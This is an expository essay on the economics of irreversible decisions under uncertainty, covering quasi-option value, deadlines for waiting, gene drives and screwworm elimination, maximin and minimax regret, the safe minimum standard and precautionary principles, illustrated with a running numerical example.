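Analysts sometimes count the value of learning twice. The 14.1 that the owner expects from waiting already includes it, so she should not add quasi-option value. When the chance that the structure matters is 1%, waiting is worth 9.51 and she should remove the structure now. If she added the quasi-option value of 0.51, she would get 10.02 and wait by mistake. The OECD's chapter warns against treating quasi-option value as one more benefit of a forest, alongside timber and recreation. It quotes the economist Myrick Freeman and his colleagues, who call quasi-option value "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures".

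Differences in terminology can have the same effect. The OECD's chapter defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of removing now or of keeping for ever, whichever is greater. In the running example, this is 4.1. Traeger calls this the Dixit–Pindyck value, and it already accounts for the gain from removing the structure now. At a 5% chance it is 1.55, which is positive, so the owner should wait. If she mistook it for Traeger's quasi-option value and compared it with the net present value of 7, she would remove the structure.

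Waiting has option value only if the owner might learn something that would change her decision, so it is a mistake to credit every delay with it. If nobody is studying the structure and nothing will happen to reveal its worth, waiting only reduces the payoff from 10 to 9. If the structure could never be worth more than 8, she would remove it for 9 whatever she found out, and learning would be worth nothing. An official who postpones a decision every year should therefore be able to say what she expects to know next year and which answer would change her mind.

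People who remember quasi-option value often forget simple option value, which is the value of still being able to act later. At a 5% chance, quasi-option value is 2.55 and simple option value is 6, for a total of 8.55 in favour of waiting. That is more than the net present value of removal, which is 7, so waiting is better. Counting only quasi-option value would make removal look clearly better.

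Quasi-option value can exceed the most the owner should pay for information. If she will learn nothing without commissioning a study, she should pay at most 4.1 for it, because without the study she would remove the structure now and get 10. A fee of 5 would be less than the quasi-option value of 5.1, but would leave her with only 9.1. Fisher and Hanemann explain that quasi-option value measures what information is worth to someone who has already decided to leave the structure standing, which is at least as much as it is worth to someone still free to remove it.

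## When waiting is the wrong choice

In the running example, waiting is on average 4.1 better than removing the structure now. Many real decisions don't meet at least one of the assumptions behind that result, and in those cases it may be right to act at once.

### When nothing is learned

Suppose the owner commissions a study that detects a valuable structure with probability *s* and never mistakes a worthless structure for a valuable one. If the study finds value, she keeps the structure, which is worth 60. Otherwise she removes it for 9. Waiting is then worth

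0.1*s* × 60 + (1 − 0.1*s*) × 9 = 9 + 5.1*s*

This is more than 10 only if *s* exceeds 1/5.1, or about 20%. Even a fairly poor study can justify waiting here, because the owner could gain far more from finding a valuable structure than she loses by the delay.

False alarms raise the standard a study must meet to justify waiting, because each one leads her to keep a worthless structure and give up 9. If the study wrongly flags a share *f* of worthless structures, waiting is worth 8.1*f* less. A study that detects half of the valuable structures and wrongly flags a tenth of the worthless ones makes waiting worth about 10.7. If it wrongly flags a fifth of them, waiting is worth 9.9, and she should remove the structure now.

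Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, doubts that some of the largest environmental uncertainties will ever be resolved. Assessments of the social costs of global warming, acid rain and species extinction keep changing, but he sees little evidence that the uncertainty is going away. In his model, officials always know what a ton of pollution costs society today, but the future cost remains uncertain however long they wait. They may still have good reason to wait, because today's cost helps them predict future costs, but an official who promised to act only once the uncertainty had gone would never act.

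### When only action brings the answer

Some questions can be answered only by acting. Sceptics who are unsure whether greenhouse gases or natural causes are warming the planet often want to postpone emission cuts until scientists know the cause. In *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2014) accept this uncertainty for the sake of argument and ask what policy would follow from it.

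To illustrate the model with invented figures, suppose the planet warms by 0.2 degrees per period at present emissions. If the cause is natural, it will keep warming at that rate whatever people emit, but if emissions are the cause, the warming will be proportional to them. Both theories predict 0.2 degrees at present emissions, so the sceptics would learn nothing from another period at that level.

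If emissions fall by half, the theories predict 0.2 and 0.1 degrees. Weather blurs the difference. Suppose it can shift the result by up to 0.08 degrees in either direction, with every shift in that range equally likely. The chance that one period settles the matter is then the gap between the predictions divided by the width of that range:

0.1 / 0.16 = 62.5%

A 10% cut in emissions would have a 12.5% chance of settling whether the gases are harmful, and an 80% cut would be certain to settle it. An equal increase would be as informative, but if it showed that the gases were harmful, nobody could remove them from the atmosphere, at least in this model. After a cut, people could always raise emissions again. Van Wijnbergen and Willems conclude that even sceptics should favor reducing emissions, in some cases by more than people who are already convinced.

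Each period in the model represents about 15 years, because it takes that long to distinguish a change in the trend from the weather. The paper cites acid rain in Norway as a precedent. Governments cut sulfur emissions while people were still fiercely debating whether pollution was making lakes and streams acidic. Several years later the water became less acidic, which persuaded even the sceptics. This settled what caused the acidity, but Pindyck's doubts are about how much acid rain costs society.

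The sceptics' premise is now hard to defend. Climate scientists have many kinds of evidence besides the trend in global temperature, and in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called human influence on warming unequivocal. But the argument still applies wherever present conditions fit two theories equally well.

It is harder to apply when the only informative action is the irreversible removal itself. An owner with a single structure cannot benefit from what its removal teaches her, so she may as well compare the 10 from removing it with the 6 from keeping it. An owner with many similar structures is in a different position. Suppose she has 20 copies of the structure in the running example, and either all of them are useful or none is. Removing all 20 now gains 200, and keeping them all for good is worth 120 on average. If she removes one now and its loss would reveal the truth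 before the second date, she can expect

10 + 0.1 × (19 × 60) + 0.9 × (19 × 9) = 277.9

She should therefore sacrifice one structure to learn about the other 19. She would learn the same thing from a trial removal that she could undo, and she would lose less.

### When keeping a structure is also irreversible

Leaving a structure in place can also cause permanent harm, as keeping the last stocks of smallpox virus might if they escaped. In the running example, waiting stops being worthwhile if the delay brings a 5% chance of a permanent loss greater than 82, because the expected loss then exceeds the value of waiting, which is 4.1 (0.05 × 82).

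In pollution policy, acting and waiting often both cause irreversible losses. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. This sunk cost is a reason to wait, but pollution that stays in the environment for decades is a reason to act now. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studies the tension between these reasons. The prospect of learning more may favor either lower emissions today or less investment in equipment that could prove useless.

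Pindyck (2001) works through a simple case in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. A government can spend $2 billion to stop a pollutant completely. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year now, and in ten years the figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The pollutant decays by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. An ordinary calculation puts the benefit of acting now at $2.5 billion, so the policy seems to be worth $0.5 billion more than it costs.

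If the government waits, it will adopt the policy in ten years only if the damage proves high. Waiting has two effects, both in today's money:

- It saves an expected $1.330 billion, because the government postpones the spending and has an even chance of never needing it.
- It causes an expected $1.243 billion of extra damage, of which $0.824 billion comes from pollution during the ten years. The rest comes from later pollution that the government would tolerate if the damage proved low.

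Waiting is better by $0.087 billion. But if the pollutant persists twice as long, decaying by only 1% a year, the extra damage rises to $1.492 billion, and the government should act at once.

A wider range of possible damage can strengthen the case for waiting, even though the worst case is worse. Suppose the damage per ton will be either $0 or $40, so that its average stays at $20. The advantage of waiting then rises from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion. Waiting lets the government avoid a wasted investment if the damage proves low, and the waste is greatest when there is no damage at all. The high figure does not affect this gain, because the government ends up with the policy whether or not it waited if the damage proves high. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle".

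The principle depends on the average staying the same. A newly discovered danger usually raises the average as well as the worst case, which strengthens the argument for acting. The example also assumes that damage rises in proportion to the pollutant, with no point at which it suddenly becomes catastrophic.

Economists have not agreed on which irreversibility matters more for climate policy, the sunk costs of cutting emissions or the persistence of greenhouse gases. Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, report that in Kolstad's numerical model, sunk costs reduced investment in cutting emissions, but the persistence of the gases did not increase it. They changed the definitions of irreversibility and let the risk of a catastrophe depend on emissions, and in their simulations persistence had the stronger effect. Fisher and Narain (2003)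 used a two-period model and found that sunk costs had the stronger effect.

The same two economists reached opposite results with different models. Someone who faces both irreversible environmental damage and irreversible spending cannot assume that irreversibility favors caution about the environment or about spending. She has to estimate how long the damage would last and how much of the spending she could recover.

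### When the choice is one of degree

The case for waiting is less secure when people can choose how much to do than when they must do everything or nothing. A landowner can often clear part of a wood, for example, and a government can cut emissions by any amount.

In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) first confirms the result for all-or-nothing choices. An owner who would leave a structure alone when she expects to learn little will also leave it alone when she expects to learn more.

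For choices about how much to do, Epstein examines how the benefit of doing slightly more at the first date depends on what the decision-maker will believe at the second. If a graph of the benefit against those beliefs curves upward, better information leads her to do more at the first date, and if it curves downward, less. If it does neither consistently, some kinds of information lead her to do more and others less.

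*Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (De Lara, 2018) describes a more intuitive way to see this, which goes back to the economists Robert Jones and Joseph Ostroy. An owner who expects to learn has the same aims as one who does not, but also wants to be able to use what she learns. If removing more now makes that information worth less to her, she will remove less than the other owner would.

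This happens in Epstein's example of a planner who can pave farmland for highways but cannot turn highways back into farmland. The more farmland is left, the more the planner can do with new information about its value, so expecting better information leads the planner to pave less.

Saving money can work the other way. Suppose a woman has 100 to spend over three years. Money she carries into the second year earns nothing, but money she carries into the third will either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal probability. She cannot get back what she has spent, so saving more in the first year leaves her more options. One might expect her to save more that year if she will learn the return before deciding how much to carry into the third.

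Whether she does depends on her elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily she shifts spending between years to get a better return. The table shows what she saves in the first year if she values all three years equally and her preferences have the standard form economists use.

| Elasticity | Saved if she will not learn the return in time | Saved if she will |
|---|---|---|
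| 2 (shifts spending readily) | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| 0.5 (prefers even spending) | 71.1 | 70.3 |

She saves more if she is willing to shift spending between years, so that she can take advantage of a high return, and less if she prefers even spending. In the second case, she expects information to help her divide her money better between the last two years, and she uses some of that gain to spend more in the first year, even though she cannot undo that spending.

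In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) show that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot show whether the prospect of learning should reduce emissions. They found another condition under which it should. But according to Narain and Fisher, that condition no longer held when Ulph and Ulph extended their model to many periods, and in those simulations the prospect of learning raised emissions.

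Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, explain why expecting better information can justify either more or less caution now. They consider a product that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that depends on total consumption over time. If society expects to learn more, it can delay sacrifices until it knows whether they are necessary, which is a reason to consume more now. But its future consumption also becomes more variable, because it will consume a lot after good news and little after bad news, and this is a reason to consume less now.

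The balance depends on people's risk aversion and their prudence, which is the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues find that the prospect of learning reduces consumption now only if prudence is more than twice as strong as risk aversion, on the usual measures of both.

In this model, for one common family of preferences, the prospect of learning more about a suspect product leads a person to consume less of it now only if her coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1. A person whose coefficient is exactly 1 would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubled or halved everything she could ever consume. Anyone who would refuse that bet has a coefficient above 1, so the prospect of learning would lead her to consume more of the product now. Many people would probably refuse it, and economic models of climate change often use coefficients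 above 1.

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply that the irreversibility effect holds much more widely than this literature suggests. One of their arguments is that the conditions of Epstein and of Gollier and colleagues are sufficient but not necessary, so the effect may hold even in models that don't meet them.

Economists have sometimes misjudged which choice is more flexible. In one of Epstein's examples, a firm has to choose the size of its factory before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers are a poor substitute for machines, only a large factory lets the firm expand its output when the price is high. Better information therefore sometimes leads the firm to build a larger factory, which contradicts the idea that better information favours flexibility only if the smaller factory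 is assumed to be more flexible. Narain and colleagues measure flexibility by the range of output the firm can reach, and show that better information always moves the firm towards the more flexible size.

They accept that the effect fails in the savings example when people strongly prefer even spending, but regard this as a special case. Their simulations suggest that the failure comes from this preference and not from risk aversion, though standard models cannot separate the two. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2007), a later version of the paper, still lists this exception.

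The two sides partly answer different questions. Gollier and colleagues ask when *every* improvement in information would lead to more caution. A model can fail that test even though the information people expect would make them more cautious. Narain and her colleagues are therefore right that failing the test does not refute the effect. But their exception may matter more than they suggest, because a preference for even consumption is a common assumption in models of whole economies.

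For most owners, the exception is unimportant. A landowner who clears part of a wood usually changes her total income only slightly, so she can add up the gains and losses from different years, and the effect is likely to hold. A government deciding how much a whole economy should consume cannot assume that the effect holds, and needs to check it in a model of its own problem.

### When delay does harm

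While an owner waits, the structure may also keep doing damage. In the running example, she should remove it now if it would do more than 4.1 of damage before she learned the answer. Proposals to eliminate a harmful species raise this problem on a much larger scale, because people or animals suffer every year that the species survives.

The World Health Organization estimates that malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, or nearly 1,700 a day, most of them young children in Africa. *Anopheles gambiae* is one of the main mosquitoes that carry the disease there. Researchers hope to suppress it with a gene drive, an engineered piece of DNA that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. In 2018, a team at Imperial College London reported that a gene drive that makes female mosquitoes sterile had wiped out caged populations within 11 generations.

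If a gene drive could prevent a tenth of malaria deaths, each year of unnecessary delay would lead to about 61,000 more deaths. People who want another year to study the mosquito's place in nature therefore need some reason to think the study could reveal comparable harm. So far there is little evidence that it would. A 2019 review by Tilly Collins and colleagues found no predator that depends on *Anopheles gambiae*. The closest case was an East African jumping spider that prefers mosquitoes full of blood, but it eats other species too. As with the yeast genes, the lack of a known function is weaker evidence when few people have looked for one.

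However, stopping malaria does not require making a mosquito species extinct. A parasite causes the disease, and some researchers are trying to spread genes that prevent mosquitoes from passing the parasite on. Bed nets, drugs and vaccines save lives in the meantime. The harm from waiting is only the deaths that a gene drive would prevent and these other methods would not. Eliminating one species might also leave other malaria mosquitoes in place.

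A gene drive is not ready to use either. In August 2025, the research group Target Malaria released genetically modified male mosquitoes without a gene drive in Burkina Faso, and the government suspended the project later that month. Ecologists can study the mosquito while developers work on the technology and seek permission to test it. Asking for more research would delay the use of a gene drive only if everything else were ready.

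The New World screwworm is a stronger candidate for elimination. This fly lays its eggs in the wounds of living animals, including people, and its maggots eat the surrounding flesh. An untreated infestation can kill a cow within two weeks. From the 1950s, American scientists fought the fly by releasing huge numbers of males sterilized with radiation. A female usually mates only once, so one that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. Governments used this method to clear the fly from the United States, Mexico and Central America, and then released sterile flies in eastern Panama to stop it returning from South America.

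North America's decades without the fly are a much better test of its ecological importance than a laboratory experiment could be. The best-known effect is that more young deer survived in Texas. But the fly disappeared from only one region, and it may have effects in South America that would not have appeared farther north.

The barrier in Panama eventually failed. Cases there rose sharply in 2023, the fly reached southern Mexico in late 2024, and in September 2025 Mexican officials found a case less than 70 miles from the US border. The US Department of Agriculture stopped imports of live Mexican cattle and planned to increase the supply of sterile flies, partly from a converted plant in southern Mexico that was due to open in 2026. Leaving a harmful species alive beyond a barrier is risky because the barrier has to work every year. Researchers in Uruguay have been working on a gene drive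 that might remove the need for a barrier.

In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (*Science*, 2025), Gregory Kaebnick and colleagues discuss the screwworm, *Anopheles gambiae* and invasive rodents, and conclude that deliberate extinction may be acceptable, but only extremely rarely. Species may have value apart from their usefulness, so a finding that nothing depends on the screwworm would not convince everyone that eliminating it is right. The severe suffering the fly causes in livestock and wild animals is a reason to eliminate it.

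The sterile-fly campaigns suggest a way to reduce the conflict. They ended most of the harm in North America while the species survived elsewhere, so governments did not have to decide about extinction first. Where a reversible measure can stop the damage, the owner should take it now and postpone only the irreversible step. The case for immediate extinction must rest on the harm that would remain after such measures, including the cost of maintaining them and the chance that they will fail.

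### How to end a wait

An owner who has a good reason to wait today can find a similar reason next year. To avoid waiting forever, she should decide at the start which finding would settle the matter, when she expects to have it, and what she will do if she doesn't have it by then.

Suppose the owner in the running example relies on a research project. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the project can answer the question at all. If it can, it has a 50% chance of doing so each year. The chance of an answer in the first year is therefore 25%, above the 20% she needs, so she should wait.

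If the year passes without an answer, the chance that the project can answer the question at all falls from one in two to one in three, and the chance of an answer in the second year is about 17%. Suppose removal would gain 9 now, or 8 after another year. She would need at least a 19% chance of an answer to justify waiting again, so she should remove the structure. She could have worked this out at the beginning and set a deadline of one year. The calculation assumes that the lack of an answer is not evidence about whether the structure is useful.

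Deadlines have to allow enough time for the evidence to appear. Van Wijnbergen and Willems describe how the European Union restricted pesticides that some scientists had linked to bee deaths. The restriction was to last two years, to allow time for learning, unless new evidence arrived sooner. The two years passed without an answer, and regulators did not finish their review until 2018, when the EU banned all outdoor use of the three pesticides. The restriction stayed in force in the meantime, so the delay did not expose the bees to the full risk.

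An owner may have good reason to extend a deadline, for example if a study is nearly complete or an unexpected result has raised a new question. She should be able to name what has changed since she set the date, and recalculate whether waiting another year is worthwhile.

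## Deciding without reliable probabilities

The value of waiting in the running example depends on the chance that the structure will prove valuable, and sometimes nobody can defend any figure for that chance. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the example of British energy planners who do not know whether homes will switch to hydrogen heating or to electric heat pumps. That depends on future governments, technology and public attitudes, and Anderson and Zachary see no reasonable way to put probabilities on it.

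People without reliable probabilities can use rules that need only a list of outcomes and payoffs, or rules that need a range of probabilities instead of a single one. These rules are all cautious in some sense, but they can lead to different decisions about whether to keep or remove the same structure.

### The running example without its probabilities

The table gives the owner's payoffs when she knows what could happen but not how likely it is.

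| Action | If it proves valuable | If it proves useless | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Keep for good | 60 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait and learn | 60 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Under maximin, the owner chooses the action whose worst outcome is best. The worst payoffs are 10, 0 and 9, so she removes the structure now.

Under minimax regret, she compares how far each action could fall short of the best action in hindsight. If the structure proves valuable, the best payoff is 60, and removing it now falls short by 50. If it proves useless, the best payoff is 10, and waiting falls short by 1. Waiting has the smallest maximum shortfall, at 1, compared with 10 for keeping the structure for good and 50 for removing it now, so she waits.

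Here, maximin leads the owner to destroy the structure, because removal guarantees 10 and waiting guarantees only 9. This differs from the common assumption that planning for the worst case means leaving things alone. She gives up a possible gain of 50 to avoid a possible loss of 1, and would do the same if the structure might be worth 60 million. Under maximin, missing that benefit does not count as a bad outcome, because she still has 10. Maximin favors keeping a structure only if the worst outcome of removing it is worse than the worst outcome of keeping it.

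Anderson and Zachary describe a related weakness of judging plans by their highest possible cost. If one scenario is disastrous whatever the planners do, this rule makes them choose the plan that does slightly better in that scenario, even if it does much worse in every other. Minimax regret avoids this because it compares plans only within each scenario.

### One species in two games

Economists had the same difficulty using worst-case reasoning to protect endangered species. *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (Bishop, 1978) used game theory, with nature as the opponent, to argue for avoiding extinctions unless the cost to society is unacceptably large. But *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard* (Ready and Bishop, 1991) found that two equally plausible games lead to opposite conclusions.

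The two are known as the insurance game and the lottery game. Suppose, using invented figures, that clearing a plant's habitat gains 10, and that a disease would cost society 60 unless the plant provided a cure. In the insurance game, the plant certainly contains a cure, but the disease may never arrive. In the lottery game, the disease is already here, but the plant may not contain a cure.

| Action | Insurance: disease arrives | Insurance: no disease | Lottery: plant has a cure | Lottery: no cure |
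|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the habitat | −50 | 10 | −50 | −50 |
| Keep the habitat | 0 | 0 | 0 | −60 |

In the insurance game, the worst outcome is −50 if society clears the habitat and 0 if it keeps it, so under maximin society keeps the habitat and protects the plant. In the lottery game, the worst outcome is −50 if society clears the habitat and −60 if it keeps it, so under maximin society clears it and lets the plant go extinct. Society then suffers the disease for certain but gains 10 from clearing the land.

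The two games have the same first column. In the second column, both payoffs are 60 lower in the lottery game than in the insurance game, because without a cure society suffers the disease whatever it does. It seems odd that a loss nobody can avoid should decide whether to keep the plant. The mathematician John Milnor proposed that a decision rule's choice should not change when the same amount is added to every action's payoff in one state of the world. Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations*, points out that the rule used by Ready and Bishop violates this condition, and recommends minimax regret instead.

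In both games, the largest regret is 10 for keeping the habitat and 50 for clearing it, so minimax regret means keeping the habitat and protecting the plant. Palmini argues that the rule shifts the burden of argument from conservationists to developers, but he accepts that the protection depends on what society gives up. If clearing the habitat gained 35 instead of 10, the largest regret would be 35 for keeping it and 25 for clearing it, and under minimax regret society should clear it.

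The running example is also a lottery game, since adding 60 to every payoff in that game gives the example's payoffs for removing the structure and for keeping it for good. An owner who used maximin would protect the structure only if she described her problem as one of insurance, where she knows what the structure can do but not whether she will need it. That description is accurate for a backup generator, but the lottery is usually a more accurate description for a gene or species that nobody understands.

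Seidl and Tisdell (2000), in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*, doubt that Palmini has rescued the game-theoretic argument. People can still disagree about which game to play and which rule to use. Minimax regret also still requires estimates of costs and benefits, which may be almost as hard to defend as the missing probabilities. The criticism is fair, but it affects minimax regret less when the regrets are far apart. The owner in the running example would still wait if the true value of a useful structure were 30 or 600 instead of 60.

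### How the list of options affects regret

Regret depends on what else the owner could have done, so adding an option that she rejects can change her choice among the others. Suppose a contractor offers to remove the structure in the running example. He will pay her 70 if it turns out to have been useless, but she must pay him 10 if it would have been valuable.

The offer raises the best payoff from a useless structure from 10 to 70. If the structure is useless, her largest regret is now 60 for removing it herself, 61 for waiting, and 70 for keeping it for good. Accepting the offer has a largest regret of 70, which occurs if the structure is valuable. Because removing the structure herself has the smallest largest regret, she turns the contractor down and removes it herself instead of waiting.

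Anderson and Zachary prove that this is a general problem. If an option is better than all the others in at least one scenario, somebody can make it win under minimax regret by adding a suitable option. This matters in practice because Britain's National Grid has used the rule, under the name "least worst regret", in its yearly decisions about which parts of the electricity network to strengthen. When several firms propose projects, one could benefit from adding a proposal it does not expect to win.

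A defender of minimax regret can reply that the list of options ought to matter, because a missed opportunity is a real loss only if the opportunity existed. Padding the list with plainly inferior options also has no effect on the choice, since an added option matters only if it is better than every existing option in at least one scenario. The owner can reduce the remaining risk by listing only available options, then checking whether the answer changes when she leaves out the ones she rejected.

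Minimax regret has other inconsistencies that are harder to explain away. When a planner compares three options two at a time, it can favor the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. The result can also depend on whether she considers projects separately or together. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, going ahead with a project costs 3 in one scenario, and skipping it costs 4 in the other. If this is the only project, the rule favors going ahead. But if there are two such projects and their costs add up, doing both could cost 6, doing neither could cost 8, and doing just one could cost at most 4, so the rule favors doing only one. Similarly, an owner who reviews her structures one by one may remove a different number than if she had reviewed them all at once.

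Maximin and minimax regret also depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. When planners have to set a single quantity, such as the capacity of a power line, Anderson and Zachary show that under fairly general conditions at most two scenarios determine the answer, however many the planners have listed. Someone who refuses to guess at probabilities may therefore rely on an equally arbitrary choice of two extreme scenarios.

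### Using a range of probabilities

An owner who knows nothing about the chances might treat each outcome as equally likely. In the running example, waiting would then be worth 34.5. But if she divided "useless" into "never useful" and "useful once but no longer", the chance that the structure was valuable would fall from a half to a third, and waiting would be worth 26. She would know no more than before, so she has little reason to trust either figure.

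A range is often easier to defend than a single probability. Suppose the owner can justify only a range of 0.5% to 20% for *p*, the chance that the structure proves valuable. Waiting is worth 9 + 51*p*, or between 9.26 and 19.2. Removing the structure now is worth 10, and keeping it for good is worth between 0.3 and 12.

Under a pessimistic rule, the owner evaluates each action at the probability in the range that is least favorable to it. Waiting is then worth only 9.26, so she removes the structure. Under a permissive rule, she may take any action that is best for at least one probability in the range. Removal is best below the break-even chance of about 2% and waiting is best above it, so she may do either. The permissive rule excludes keeping the structure for good, because that is never the best action within the range.

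The pessimistic rule, unlike maximin, still takes account of the stakes. If the structure could be worth 600 instead of 60, waiting would be worth about 12 even at a chance of 0.5%, and the owner would wait. She would also wait in the original example if she could raise the lower end of the range to 2%. More research into whether the chance could be as high as 30% would not change her decision.

She can also use the range of probabilities to compare regret. Anderson and Zachary describe a family of rules for choosing the option with the lowest worst-case expected cost or regret over a set of permitted probabilities. Removing the structure now has an expected regret of up to 0.2 × 50 = 10, while waiting has at most 0.995 × 1, or about 1, so under the regret rule she waits. This rule becomes ordinary minimax regret if the set includes every possible probability, and ordinary expected value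 if it includes only one.

The permissive rule can make the owner worse off when she decides repeatedly. It allows her to wait this year and then remove the structure next year, even if she has learned nothing in between. She then ends up with 9 when she could have had 10. To avoid this, she should choose a complete plan at the start, including a deadline, instead of picking any permitted action each year.

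Often she does not need to choose between these rules, because she only has to decide whether the chance is above or below 2%. People who cannot agree whether it is 5% or 30% may still agree that it is above 2%, and all the rules based on a range would then favor waiting.

### The safe minimum standard

Bishop's rule about extinction comes from the safe minimum standard of conservation, which the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup introduced in his 1952 book *Resource Conservation*. Seidl and Tisdell explain that he meant it for renewable resources, such as species and groundwater, that cannot recover at an acceptable cost once they fall too low. He called this dangerous range the "critical zone" and proposed keeping resources out of it. Because nobody knows exactly where the zone begins, he preferred to set standards for how people use a resource rather than specify an exact minimum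 quantity.

Ciriacy-Wantrup thought society should meet the standard as cheaply as possible, but should not try to calculate whether the standard itself was worthwhile, because the losses from going below it were too uncertain. He thought the cost of meeting it would usually be small compared with those possible losses. Seidl and Tisdell doubt this is still true, since pressure on the environment has grown so much since the 1950s.

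Bishop's exception for unacceptably large costs makes the standard more flexible. In *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, Bishop and Scott call the standard a "soft constraint". Analysts first assume that the species must survive, then work out what the present generation would have to give up to ensure this. Society can then decide whether that cost is too high. In the running example, the cost is 10 for keeping the structure permanently but only 1 for keeping it until the owner knows more.

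One reason to pay more than an ordinary calculation would justify is that most of the risk falls on people who are not yet alive. Bishop and Scott compare the present generation to a trustee, whom American law requires to be more careful with other people's property than a business owner has to be with her own. They also argue that decisions about extinction involve "nescience", meaning that people do not know all the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. A simple rule of thumb may then be more sensible than a calculation that leaves out outcomes nobody has thought of.

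Many economists doubt that the potential losses are large enough to justify such a rule. Bishop and Scott discuss work by David Simpson and Amy Craft, who valued species as possible sources of new drugs. In one scenario, an additional species was worth about $33,000, and losing a quarter of all species would cost $111 billion, or about 0.01% of the world's output. There are so many species that losing a few has little effect on the search for drugs.

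Bishop and Scott reply that these figures leave out farming, energy and the services that keep ecosystems working. The calculation also assumed that existing drugs are good substitutes for new ones. Aspirin relieves some symptoms of AIDS, but few patients would accept it in place of a treatment. Craft and Simpson later found that the estimated value of a species depends strongly on this assumption. Large losses therefore remain possible, but the low estimates make it harder to claim that every species deserves expensive protection.

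The vaguest part of the standard is the word "unacceptable". Seidl and Tisdell argue that cost-benefit analysis cannot define it, because people have to decide how to share the costs as well as how large a cost to accept. A ban on clearing a forest may cost a rich country little but ruin the farmers who live beside it. If the rest of the world compensated the farmers, the ban could become acceptable.

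In *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems*, Margolis and Nævdal derive conditions under which a safe minimum standard is the best policy by ordinary economic criteria, and others under which planners can dismiss it. They conclude that planners can check these conditions with quite limited information about the possible damage. If so, supporters of such a standard may sometimes be able to defend it without rejecting cost-benefit reasoning.

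### Versions of the precautionary principle

The safe minimum standard applies to natural resources, whereas the precautionary principle can apply to almost any threat. Versions of the principle differ mainly in how much evidence of danger they require and what they demand in response. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the Rio Declaration's version and a stronger one, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote at the Wingspread conference in 1998. The Wingspread version covers any threat to health or the environment, not only serious or irreversible ones, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

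Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes two narrower principles. Under one of them, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who know too little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay for an option to prevent it later, much as the owner in the running example pays 1 to keep the structure for the time being. The principle favors buying the option, but regulators still need some idea of the probabilities to decide how much it is worth.

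Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He gives several reasons for it. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from an unlikely catastrophe. Politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And when people cannot assign probabilities, they cannot calculate the expected loss. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he describes maximin as an appealing rule under uncertainty, particularly for extremely bad outcomes.

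Sunstein limits both principles. Regulation can cause irreversible harm too, and removing the worst possibility sometimes creates more serious problems than it solves.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner draws on John Rawls's theory of justice to set out more exact conditions for using maximin. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities or have good reason to distrust the ones they have, they must care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options must be ones that might lead to outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, so that nobody can invoke the principle merely by imagining a disaster.

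The running example meets only the first of Rawls's conditions. The owner would care a great deal about getting 60 instead of the guaranteed 10, and she could easily live with 9. Under Gardiner's principle, she therefore doesn't have to remove the structure. Suppose instead that removing an old sea wall would bring her a gain of 10 that she hardly needs, but might drown a village. Keeping the wall carries no comparable danger. All the conditions now hold, and under maximin she should keep the wall.

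Gardiner's conditions remove the most absurd results of maximin, but somebody has to judge whether a threat is realistic, and that judgment resembles an estimate of probability. The principle can still be useful, because people can often agree that a danger has a plausible mechanism long before they can agree on how probable it is.

### Harm that spreads

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) would limit strict precaution to "ruin", meaning total, irrecoverable harm such as the extinction of humanity or of all life. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays in one place. The choice between the two depends mainly on whether the harm could spread through a connected system. Scientists can sometimes determine this without knowing exactly what would go wrong, and no one has to calculate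 the probability of ruin.

They argue that small risks of ruin add up, as the risks of many removals do, so people who treat each risk as a single exception will eventually be ruined. They also argue that because ruin is permanent, its harm is effectively infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that seeing no sign of danger so far is not reassuring, because the first clear evidence of ruin would arrive too late to prevent it. They conclude that governments should severely limit genetically modified organisms, whose effects might spread around the world, but need not treat nuclear energy the same way, because its harm is more limited and better understood.

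The accumulation argument is convincing when the risk per action stays above some minimum. If each action were half as risky as the one before, starting at one in 10,000, the total risk would never exceed two in 10,000, so ruin would not be inevitable. Ruin is also not inevitable if society takes a dangerous step only once.

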